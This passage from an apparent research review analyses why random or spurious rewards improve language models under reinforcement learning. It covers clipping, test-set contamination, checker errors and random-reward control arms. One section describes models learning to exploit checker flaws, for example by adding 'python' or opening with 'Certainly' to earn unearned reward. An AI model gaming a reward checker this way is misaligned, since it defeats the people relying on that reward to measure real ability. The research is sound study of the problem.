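The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers, so the rewards and answers alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison using the earlier checkpoint's answers is fragile, because one run rose by 66.5 points and accounted for 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain. The other comparison does not depend on a single run like this. Both learners also gained more from the later checkpoint's answers, so rollout quality may still matter, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Mao and colleagues conclude that the outcome also depends on abilities the starting model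 has but does not yet use reliably.

### Whether seed variance explains the disagreement

The two clipping experiments used the same model, training questions and reward probability, but reached different results.

| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Default test procedure of OpenRLHF | verl |
| Prompt | Alibaba's default system prompt | verl's default prompt |
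| Runs per setting | Several seeds | Six, where stated |
| With clipping | Consistent gains | Gains in some runs, declines in others |
| Without clipping | No average gain, with high scores in some runs | Frequent gains |

The prompt could matter a lot, since changing it alone raised this model's starting score from 49.4% to 63.2%. A higher starting score leaves less room for improvement, so random declines become easier to see. Exactly how the prompts differ is unclear, because Chen and colleagues write that the prompt in *Spurious Rewards* did not ask for a boxed answer, while Shao and colleagues say the default system prompt does.

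The number of updates per batch is another possible cause. Shao and colleagues made eight, which gives the ratios a chance to reach the clipping limits. Chen and colleagues list a batch size of 128, and if their software counted questions instead of rollouts, the number of updates could have been different. Comparing how often clipping took effect in the two experiments would help settle this.

Chance could also account for much of the disagreement. Suppose clipping raises the probability of a successful run from 50% to 80%. If a researcher trains six models with clipping and six without, the unclipped group will have at least as many successes as the clipped group about one time in five. Detecting a difference of this size 80% of the time would take about 39 runs of each kind, or roughly 15,000 processor-hours at 192 processor-hours per run. Neither experiment came close to that number of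 runs, so both are compatible with a real but moderate benefit from clipping.

Seed variance is a less convincing explanation for the consistent gains that Shao and colleagues saw with clipping. If a clipped run had an even chance of success, six runs would all succeed less than 2% of the time. The two training set-ups therefore probably differed in some way. Shao and colleagues kept clipping as their explanation in their February 2026 revision, two months after the paper by Chen and colleagues appeared.

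Modifying clipping would be a cleaner test than removing it. If the same limits applied to positive and negative advantages, the last column of the derivation would be zero in every row, so the updates from random rewards would average to zero. Tokens outside the limits would still stop contributing to the update, which should keep some of the protection against large changes. If the gains persisted over a few dozen runs with this rule, the bias that Shao and colleagues derived could not be causing them.

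## Memorised test questions and tests on fresh problems

Shao and colleagues attributed much of the gain from random rewards to reasoning in Python. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a July 2025 paper from Fudan University that AAAI published in March 2026, instead proposed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original training data included many of the test questions and that random rewards help the model recall the answers. If so, the gains should disappear on questions written after Alibaba trained the model.

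### Completing a question from its opening words

The Fudan team tested for memorised questions by giving each model the first part of a question and checking whether its continuation matched the rest exactly. For example, Qwen2.5-7B received "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and completed the MATH-500 question word for word. The question asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and the model went on to give the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

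The table gives results in percent. The completion columns show how often each model reproduced a question after seeing 60% of it, and the last two columns show how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right final answer.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes it | Llama-3.1-8B completes it | Qwen answers, whole question | Qwen answers, first 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 |
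| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 43.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 2.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions in AIME 2025 or this version of LiveMathBench, both of which are newer than the model. On AMC, its accuracy was still 43.4% when it was given only the first 40% of each question. It could not have solved those problems without the rest of the text, so this is strong evidence that it had memorised many of the older questions.

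However, a model can sometimes guess the rest of a question it has never seen. With 80% of each question visible, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 questions and 10% of AIME 2025 questions, although the AIME questions were new to it. The Fudan team also contrasts Qwen's 53.6% accuracy in answering partial MATH-500 questions with Llama's 2.4%, but this Llama model answered only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% on complete questions to 15.0% on partial ones, a much larger relative drop than Qwen's.

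A model can have a low completion rate even if it was trained on the questions. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of MATH-500, while Qwen3-14B, the version with further training for conversation, completed only 7.4%. The further training made the memorised text harder to detect with this test, even though the model had already been exposed to it.

The chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's reply, also had a large effect. Adding it lowered the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 under greedy decoding from 72.2% to 50.6%, and its accuracy on partial questions from 53.6% to 20.2%. The random-reward model in *Spurious Rewards* finished at 70.8%, slightly below the untrained model's score without the template. The Fudan team concludes that much of the apparent gain comes from adapting to the template. Since the template also interferes with recall,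 adapting to it could restore memorised answers as well as ordinary problem-solving.

### Random arithmetic as a clean test

To test the explanation on questions that could not have leaked, the Fudan team wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with a given number of steps, it picks two shorter expressions at random and joins them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. One five-step problem is

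45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

which equals about 8586.00037. There are 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps.

Exact answers to such problems are rare, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give the model little to learn from. The team therefore gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

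where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns almost full reward. An answer of 8500 loses the whole first half because it is more than 1 away, but it is only 1% off in relative terms, so it still earns about 0.495.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of five steps and, separately, of ten steps, and held back 300 of each length for testing. The results depended strongly on the reward:

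- Correct rewards improved the model steadily. It eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model.
- Random rewards made training unstable, with small and unreliable gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones.
- Rewards for matching the model's most common wrong answer also gave no reliable gain.
- Inverted rewards, which paid more for worse answers, quickly destroyed the model's performance.

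The Fudan team argues that these results rule out mathematical strength as the explanation, because a strong model should also benefit from random rewards on fresh problems. But besides using fresh questions, the experiment changed the kind of task, the training questions and the form of the correct reward. A MATH-500 problem usually requires choosing a method, while a RandomCalculation problem specifies every operation and tests whether the model can carry them out accurately. Switching to a better method, which Shao and colleagues consider important, offers little help with RandomCalculation problems.

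The model was also less sure of its answers to the ten-step problems, where a typical digit had a probability of about 50%, whereas the digits in MATH-500 answers usually had high probabilities. The Fudan team uses this difference to explain the results through clipping, which favours tokens that are already likely. But a model can be confident because it remembers an answer or because the problem is easy, so this explanation would also apply to easy problems the model had not memorised. Fresh problems that the model already solves about as often as those in MATH-500 would make a better control.

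### Gains without signs of memorisation

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to that control. They trained models on logic puzzles and tested them on KOR-Bench, whose questions supply their own rules, so outside knowledge is of little use. When shown 80% of each Operation question in KOR-Bench, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B completed any of them exactly. KOR-Bench also appeared in October 2024, after the release of both model families.

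| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation |
|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 27.2% | 60.4% |
| Correct | 82.4% | 76.0% |
| Random | 53.6% | 69.2% |
| Incorrect | 60.8% | 70.0% |

Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8. The scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests that the test had 250 questions. If Llama's scores before and after training are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 4.3 points. Llama's gain is therefore only slightly more than two standard errors, while Qwen's is about six. Neither calculation includes variation between training runs.

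Qwen's gain on these questions is therefore unlikely to come from memorised answers. Llama's gain is unlikely to come from using Python, because it wrote no code on these questions before or after training with random rewards. Qwen may have improved partly by learning to format its answers properly, since a reward for format alone added 10 points. Llama's gain is also consistent with Chen and colleagues' clipping experiments, in which another Llama-based model improved.

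These results show that random rewards can help without contamination. They do not establish how much contamination contributed on MATH-500, where the completion test gives clear evidence of it. Mao and colleagues distinguish remembering an answer from learning how to answer, and a single training run can improve both.

### Looking for recall inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the process that recalls memorised answers. They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. During training on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. The researchers interpret the Qwen pattern as a sign that the model was retrieving memorised answers while getting worse at modelling the questions.

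Yan and colleagues then compared questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which they call leaked, with questions on which its result was stable. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the two groups diverged most at layers 18 to 20. To test whether these layers mattered, they restored the original weights in part of each one. Accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on stable questions barely changed.

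The way the leaked questions were selected weakens this result, because a question can change from wrong to right when the model recalls the answer, finishes its reasoning or is luckier on the second attempt. The untrained model scored 78% on the leaked questions in this experiment, although the researchers had chosen questions it had got wrong. Training therefore added 20 points, and restoring the old weights removed 12 of them.

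Yan and colleagues chose Minerva as a second contaminated benchmark because its scores changed greatly under spurious rewards. But in the Fudan tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of Minerva's 272 questions when given the first 60% of each. A large gain on Minerva is therefore at least as good an argument for some other cause as for memorised questions.

In their most informative test, the researchers weakened the suspected recall process only when a detector flagged a question as leaked. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, and none on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The intervention made the model fail 19 of the 128, so about 15% of the newly correct MATH-500 answers depended on the weakened part of the network. The other 85% survived, though some of them could also depend on memory, because the intervention only halved the activity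 of 50 neurons in one layer.

Spurious rewards also produced small gains on LiveMathBench. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute to better formatting or to abilities the model already had. Their evidence therefore supports more than one cause of the gains from spurious rewards.

### Training on the test set itself

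A model can also meet test questions during reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, did this on purpose to see how much it helped. They trained one copy of a model with GRPO on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then tested both on the test questions. Their measure, the Oracle Performance Gap, is

OPG = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set

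Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 68.8% on MATH. It reached 74.04% after training on the benchmark's training questions and 74.00% after training on its test questions. On three other benchmarks, including school-level word problems and medical exam questions, the scores from the two training sets were within 0.4 points of each other. The gap was also small for Llama-3-8B and with the DAPO algorithm.

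Supervised fine-tuning gave a very different result. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions to the training questions and 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test set. Both scores are below the starting 68.8%, so this fine-tuning made the model worse, which may exaggerate the contrast between the two methods.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that unseen test questions from the same source are no longer a useful measure of generalisation. Their result could also mean that the model learned something from the training questions that carried over fully to similar ones. GRPO uses only the model's own attempts, and with the five rollouts per question used here, a question that the model solves 5% of the time produces no correct attempt 77% of the time. Leaked questions are therefore probably more harmful in a model's original training, where their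 solutions may appear in full, than in a short period of reinforcement learning.

The same study changed the rules of MATH problems. One altered problem required adding and subtracting before multiplying and dividing. Under that rule, (3x − 2)/(x − 2) equals 3 when x is 0, but the model used the ordinary order and answered 1. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary questions and 41.2% on altered ones. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

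The researchers interpret these falls as a sign that the models recite instead of reasoning. Ignoring an unusual instruction is a weakness, but it is different from remembering the answer to a particular problem. People also make similar mistakes when a familiar rule changes. The comparison leaves out the models' scores on the altered questions before reinforcement learning, so the falls cannot be attributed to that training.

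Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested how far gains extend beyond the training material. They trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80, arranged by how much their wording and content differed from the training problems. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The gain shrank with each less similar group, which is better evidence that gains depend on similarity to the training problems than the final loss alone, since 2.5 points is only two questions out of 80.

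### Scoring models on new competitions

Competitions provide new problems every year, and their writers try not to repeat old ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at ETH Zurich, tests models on these problems within hours or days of a competition. It samples four answers per question, and its leaderboard marks any model released after the competition.

To separate contamination from differences in difficulty between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, they also looked up the scores at the same points in each year's ranking of human participants. A model that matched the top 1% of people in 2025, for example, should also have matched the top 1% in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent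 student tournament run by Harvard and MIT.

This method assumes that a change in difficulty affects people and models equally, which may not hold when only 30 questions change. But to explain the results, difficulty alone would have to affect many models in the same direction on AIME and much less on HMMT. Contamination of AIME 2024 is the simpler explanation, and the completion test independently supports it for the Qwen models.

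Even new competitions can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME questions and one HMMT question. Most were easy, and the researchers judged them too few and too simple to change the overall results.

Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that MathArena retired such competitions because the best models scored highly on them and because of concerns about contamination. Its questions now come from recent research papers, including a set of final-answer problems that the team replaces almost every month and retires after three months. Models work without internet access so that they cannot look up the source papers. A model's scores on question sets from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, which suggests that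 the replacement schedule works.

Each monthly set costs about $100 in model use and takes a day of human checking, so fresh questions need not be expensive. But research mathematics is a poor test for the small models in most RLVR experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already fails 93% of LiveMathBench, and researchers cannot learn much about a training method from a test on which nearly every answer is wrong. Those experiments need new questions about as hard as those in MATH-500.

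### How much a fresh test can settle

A gain on questions written after a model was trained cannot come from memorising them. It can still come from formatting, the token limit or an understated baseline, which affect old and new questions alike.

A gain that disappears on new questions is hard to interpret, because new tests are often harder as well. The comparison is much more informative if researchers match old and new questions by the starting model's success rate and test the same trained models on both. Some of those models should be trained with correct rewards and others with random rewards. If correct rewards help on both sets and random rewards help only on the old one, memorisation is a much more likely explanation than difficulty.

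Smaller gains take more new questions to detect. For a model that scores around 50%, Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons implies that about 43 questions are enough to detect a 21.4-point gain 80% of the time. The random-reward gain shrinks to about 6.5 points when measured from the standardised baseline, and detecting it equally reliably takes about 464 questions. AIME 2025 has 30 questions and LiveMathBench has 100, so a small gain from random rewards could easily go unnoticed on either.

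## Random rewards tried on more models, tasks and checkpoints

Most experiments with random rewards start from finished models, so they cannot show when in its development a model begins to benefit from such rewards. Mao and colleagues studied this with OLMo-2-7B because the Allen Institute has released checkpoints from throughout its training.

### 444 training runs from 37 checkpoints

Mao and colleagues took 25 checkpoints from pretraining on about 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text, and 12 from mid-training, a shorter stage with more carefully selected data, including school-level mathematics problems. From each checkpoint they ran GRPO four times with correct rewards and eight times with rewards set by coin flips. Each run made 500 updates, each using four rollouts for one question, and trained only a small set of added parameters. A program generated the arithmetic word problems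 from templates, 800 for training and 200 for testing, so memorised answers are unlikely to affect the results much.

The table gives average final scores in percent for some of the checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Start | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Lowest and highest random run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 and 2.0 |
| Pretraining, 839 billion | 3.5 | 31.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 and 4.0 |
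| End of pretraining | 2.5 | 82.0 | 6.8 | 2.0 and 13.0 |
| Mid-training, 5 billion | 13.5 | 99.4 | 40.3 | 2.5 and 77.5 |
| Mid-training, 13 billion | 19.0 | 99.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 and 20.0 |
| Mid-training, 21 billion | 26.0 | 99.5 | 39.3 | 3.0 and 89.5 |
| Mid-training, 50 billion | 20.5 | 99.4 | 13.8 | 0.0 and 23.5 |

Mao and colleagues distinguish three stages. A "dormant" checkpoint improves with neither correct nor random rewards, a "receptive" one improves only with correct rewards, and an "autodidactic" (self-taught) one can also improve with random rewards. The third stage can be unstable. Random rewards produced large gains in four of eight runs after 5 billion tokens of mid-training, but no large gains after 13 billion.

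Across all the mid-training checkpoints, random rewards lowered the score in 56 of 96 runs, raised it in 39 and left it unchanged in one. The average score still rose by about 3.7 points, because 22 runs gained more than ten points. Across the pretraining checkpoints, the score rose in 101 of 200 runs and fell in 75, but only six runs gained more than ten points.

Many of the gains did not last. During mid-training, 35 random runs scored at least 50% on one or more of the tests held every 100 updates, but only 15 finished at 50% or above. Counting each run's best checkpoint instead of its final score would therefore more than double the number of successes. Mao and colleagues also extended the experiment at the last checkpoint to 32 random runs. Of these, 25 lowered the score and six raised it. The best run finished at 78.0%, while 15 finished at 5% or below.

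The same order appeared on other tasks and models, with different timing. On questions about invented people and cities, correct rewards raised an early checkpoint's accuracy from 3% to 97%, while random rewards never raised it above 26%, about the level of guessing. With mid-training checkpoints, the best random runs on this task reached 81%. For the small model SmolLM2-1.7B, correct rewards eventually worked well, but no random run gained more than ten points. For OLMo-3-7B, four of eight random runs gained more than ten points with checkpoints from late in mid-training. The study comprised 932 runs, including the programming tests, experiments on altered questions and the shared-answer comparison of two checkpoints.

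A separate set of 55 runs also bears on the dispute over clipping. Clipping never took effect in these runs, yet five of the 15 that used random rewards and groups of four gained more than ten points.

### Correcting for 290 tests

Mao and colleagues ran 290 exploratory significance tests. If there were no real differences, about 14 or 15 would pass at the 5% level by chance, so they applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Only two results stayed significant after correcting for all 290 tests. Both were about how much random rewards changed a model, not whether they improved it.

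Some of the failures are due to the small number of seeds. With random rewards, the average final score was 17.3 points higher in mid-training than in pretraining, and it was higher for all eight seeds. But the smallest two-sided p-value a permutation test can give on eight pairs is 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, and correcting for the 12 tests in the same group raises that to 0.094. With four seeds, the minimum is 0.125 even before correction, so the 80-point gains from correct rewards could not reach significance either.

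### Correct answers and readable answers

The results depend heavily on the scoring program. The main program looks for a marked answer and, if there is none, can use the last number in the response instead. Under a strict rule that required the answer on a marked line, all 15 random-reward runs that had finished at 50% or more fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. In at least some cases the model had solved the problem but left out the marker, so the strict rule understates the model's arithmetic ability.

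The main program can also understate the starting scores. Some checkpoints answer the question and then write another one, so the last number belongs to the wrong problem. When Mao and colleagues counted only the text before the next question, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and the one from early mid-training at 14.5% instead of 13.5%. Much of the 79.5-point gain that correct rewards gave the checkpoint from the end of pretraining could therefore come from learning to stop after answering the question.

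This affects the experiment in which both checkpoints trained on identical answers and random rewards. By the second count, the later checkpoint rose to about 39% on average, while the earlier one fell to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on which model had written the answers. The later checkpoint still benefited more, but it no longer started out stronger. Only one of the six tests planned for this experiment passed the Holm correction under the main scoring. That test showed that the later checkpoint changed more when trained on the earlier one's answers, which is weaker than showing that it improved more.

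### Training on meaningless questions

Mao and colleagues then changed the training questions but kept the random rewards and the arithmetic test. They used the last mid-training checkpoint, which started at about 20.5%. All but the last type of input kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer.

| Training input | Runs | Gained more than 10 points | Finished at 5% or below | Best final score |
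|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 3 | 15 | 78.0% |
| The same problems with words shuffled | 16 | 2 | 6 | 55.5% |
| Unrelated general-knowledge questions | 16 | 2 | 1 | 86.5% |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 4 | 8 | 68.5% |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 0 | 0 | 23.0% |

With random tokens, the score changed by 12.6 points on average when the instruction was present and by 1.1 points when it was absent. The score changed by more than ten points in half of the runs with the instruction and in none of the runs without it. These are the two differences that remained significant after the full correction. The instruction probably mattered because the test questions also used it, so training on it changed how the model responded to them. The two sets of random tokens also differed slightly, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the instruction.

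Qwen2.5-7B responded similarly. It started at about 44%. Its runs finished between 0% and 91.5% with the instruction, and between 43% and 51% without it. Eight runs of each kind were too few for this difference to remain statistically significant after the correction.

### What a response to random rewards measures

Mao and colleagues propose using random-reward training to look for "dormant capability", meaning ability that a model has but does not yet use reliably. Training a model on correct answers cannot easily detect this, because the training may itself teach the task. Random rewards avoid this problem because they carry no information about which answers are correct.

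They define reachability as the highest average score that any permitted training procedure can achieve from a given checkpoint within a fixed budget. If the permitted procedures exclude feedback on correctness, random-reward training is one of them, so

average gain from random rewards ≤ largest average gain possible without correct feedback

The average gain from random rewards is therefore a lower limit on what the model can reach without feedback about correctness. The best run at each checkpoint, which the paper's main charts show, does not give such a limit, because choosing it by test score uses information about correctness. Choosing one run out of eight adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but this can make a large difference. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the average gain was 26.8 points and the best was 64.

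It is still unclear how a model uses this ability. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model may be combining skills it already has, or may just be learning to produce correct answers more reliably.

### Tasks on which a model is already strong

Wu and colleagues studied finished models. They propose that several surprising training methods work only when the model is already strong at the task, which they measure by its pass@k before training. These methods include inaccurate rewards, training on one example, and negative-only training, in which the model learns only from incorrect rollouts.

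They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps, separately on mathematics and on logic puzzles. They classed Qwen as strong at mathematics, and both models as strong at the Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench. They classed both as weak on SynLogic, a collection of 35 puzzle types. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 (strong) | Qwen, SynLogic (weak) | Llama, Operation (strong) | Llama, MATH-500 (weak) |
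|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | +30.2 | +41.1 | +15.6 | +6.1 |
| Random rewards | +16.7 | +8.7 | +8.8 | −5.7 |
| Incorrect rewards | +16.2 | −1.5 | +9.6 | −6.1 |
| One selected example | +24.4 | −0.7 | +8.8 | −2.2 |
| Negative-only | +27.9 | 0.0 | +6.8 | +4.4 |

Correct rewards helped in all four cases, while the other methods worked mainly where the model was strong. Negative-only training probably failed on SynLogic because Qwen solved only 1.5% of the puzzles at the start. When nearly every attempt is wrong, discouraging one wrong answer mostly makes other wrong answers more likely. Training only on correct rollouts raised Qwen's SynLogic score to 24.8%.

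The pattern has exceptions. Negative-only training gave Llama most of the available gain on MATH-500, where Wu and colleagues classed Llama as weak. Incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores on Counterfactual, where they classed both as strong. Wu and colleagues set no numerical threshold for strength. They classed Qwen as weak on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, although its starting score was higher there (45.2%) than on MATH-500 (40.8%). They report one score per setting and don't estimate the variation between training runs.

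One result raises doubts about the logic scores. The selected puzzle was so hard that Qwen earned no reward for it in 300 steps, so training should have left the model almost unchanged. Yet the paper reports that Qwen's Operation score rose from 27.2% to 69.2% after this training. Unless the score belongs to a different run, the trained and untrained models were probably tested under different conditions. Such a difference could also have inflated the 26.4-point gain from random rewards on Operation, which would weaken the evidence that random rewards can raise scores on questions the model hasn't memorised.

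### Random and systematic errors in rewards

Coin-flip rewards are an extreme case of a common problem, since every automatic checker makes some mistakes. *Checking the Checkers*, which surveys 58 studies, separates random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Systematic errors depend on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword.

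Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. For random errors, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Theory predicts that learning slows in proportion as J falls towards zero, stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. A coin flip accepts half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so J is zero. J is also zero if every answer has a 0.001 chance of a reward.

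Experiments covered by the survey broadly agree with the theory. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, which makes J equal to 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversed rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower the final score when the training budget is fixed or a penalty limits how far the model can drift.

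The effect of systematic errors depends on whether the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker instead wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. Errors that a model can't trigger do less damage. In one programming experiment, faulty tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

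The "python" result contrasts with that of Shao and colleagues. In their experiment, rewarding the same word improved Qwen2.5-Math models, which already used code well. The survey likewise concludes that a model's existing tendencies can override the prediction based on J.

### Placebos for an added training target

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to complete household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game. The training included an auxiliary loss, an extra update that taught the model to correctly describe what it would observe next. To test this loss, Wang used placebo versions that trained the model to write something uninformative instead, while keeping the main reward correct.

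| Target of the extra update | Tasks completed in 140 games, seed 0 |
|---|---|
| No extra update | 42.9% |
| No target, but two training passes per batch | 48.6% |
| Correct descriptions | 68.6% |
| Correct descriptions shuffled among situations | 81.4% |
| Random vocabulary in the same format | 87.1% |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% |

Correct descriptions produced a gain of 25.7 points, but random vocabulary produced a gain of 44.2, so accurate descriptions were not necessary. Without the placebos, the gain from correct descriptions would have looked like a benefit of learning to predict the environment. The control with two training passes gained little, so extra computation is an unlikely explanation. Wang attributes the benefit to the update acting as a regulariser, meaning that it steadies training whatever its content.

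Three training seeds support the main finding, though with smaller differences. On the short tests held during training, random vocabulary averaged 70.6%, correct descriptions 60.9% and the baseline 46.7%. This does not show that nonsense is better than correct descriptions, and the benefit may not extend to other tasks. In an online-shopping environment, correct descriptions helped with one seed and hurt with another. With an 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs with correct descriptions collapsed to zero, while the single run with shuffled descriptions reached 79.3%.

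### Random rewards as a control group

A random-reward arm is a set of runs that use the same recipe as the main experiment but assign rewards by coin flip. The difference between the correct-reward arm's average final score and the random-reward arm's estimates how much correct feedback contributed. The starting score cancels out, so an understated baseline does not affect this estimate.

| Model and test | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards | Difference |
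|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 41.1 | 8.7 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 6.1 | −5.7 | 11.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, end of pretraining, arithmetic | 79.5 | 4.3 | 75.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, early mid-training, arithmetic | 85.9 | 26.8 | 59.1 |

The first row comes from Shao and colleagues. The differences vary so widely that a control result on one model and task is weak evidence about another. Even two checkpoints of one model can differ greatly, so the control has to start from the same checkpoint as the main experiment.

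Random rewards can also make a model worse, and then the difference between the scores with correct and random rewards overstates how much correct rewards improved the original model. After 13 billion tokens of mid-training, OLMo-2 finished at 99.4% with correct rewards and 7.3% with random ones. The difference is 92.1 points, but correct rewards raised the starting score by only 80.4. A paper should therefore also report the starting score, measured in the same way.

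The random arm usually needs more runs than the correct one. In early mid-training, the eight random runs had a standard deviation of 33 points, so their average had a standard error of about 12. The four correct runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The arms should also differ only in their rewards, but in the experiments by Mao and colleagues, the random runs had an extra term in the training objective, with a weight of 0.01.

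Correct rewards also teach a model to finish its answers and present them properly, so even a large difference between the correct-reward and random-reward arms does not show what the model learned from correct feedback. A third arm that rewards any readable answer can estimate how much of the gain comes from better completion and presentation. *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting both random-reward and format-reward arms, for more than one model family and on benchmarks newer than the models.

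## Tests that show a training pipeline is working

Control runs and repeated training compare scores, but they don't test whether the code does what its author intended. With the DeepSpeed bug, models still improved even though most of their training examples had no effect. A more direct check is to run the pipeline on a problem whose correct outcome is already known.

### A constant reward must change nothing

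With a constant reward, every response in a group gets the same reward, so GRPO's rewards should have no effect on the update. *ExTra* (2026) proves this and notes that only a drift penalty, if the recipe has one, can still act. To run the test, the tester switches off that penalty and any other term that acts without rewards, such as weight decay or an entropy bonus, and trains for a few steps. The parameters should be identical before and after.

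Giving every rollout the same reward catches updates that come from somewhere other than the reward. It can also expose rounding faults. In double-precision arithmetic, the mean of three rewards of 0.1 is slightly above 0.1, so all three fall below the computed mean. Code that divides by the tiny standard deviation without first adding a small constant then gives each rollout an advantage of about −1. A reward of exactly 1 would not trigger this fault, so it helps to try several values.

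A test in which every advantage is zero misses any fault that multiplies the advantage, such as a reversed sign, because the product is still zero. Rewarding a harmless word can catch a reversed sign, because the word should quickly become more common if the sign is correct, as "python" did within 20 steps in the experiment by Shao and colleagues.

### An easy task must be learned

Verma used Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. In the first version, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every rollout before it reached an answer, so the model could learn nothing. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off only about 3% of rollouts, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

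Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, built a stricter version. They sampled 40 answers to each problem in the MATH dataset from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation and kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. At those rates, eight rollouts are all correct or all wrong at most about 17% of the time, so nearly every question gives the model something to learn from. An algorithm passes if its accuracy on these training problems settles above a high threshold, such as 95%.

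Failing the test is informative because the model could already solve every problem some of the time. Passing is weaker evidence, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. A model can reach 95% on a fixed set of problems by memorising them, and it can also get there despite a fault that only slows training.

### A known recipe must reproduce its curve

Reproducing a published run can reveal faults that weaken training without stopping it. Verma's reference run trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Accuracy on 1,319 test questions rose from 81.7% to 93.0% at step 50 and 94.6% at step 100, then stayed between 94.5% and 94.9% until step 250. The standard error at that accuracy is about 0.6 points, so a reproduction that levelled off at 90% would suggest a real difference in the code or settings.

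A reproduction that matches the original's final score could still be faulty, because scores on this test are so close to the ceiling that a weaker pipeline might eventually reach the same score. The early part of the training curve is therefore more useful than the end for checking the pipeline.

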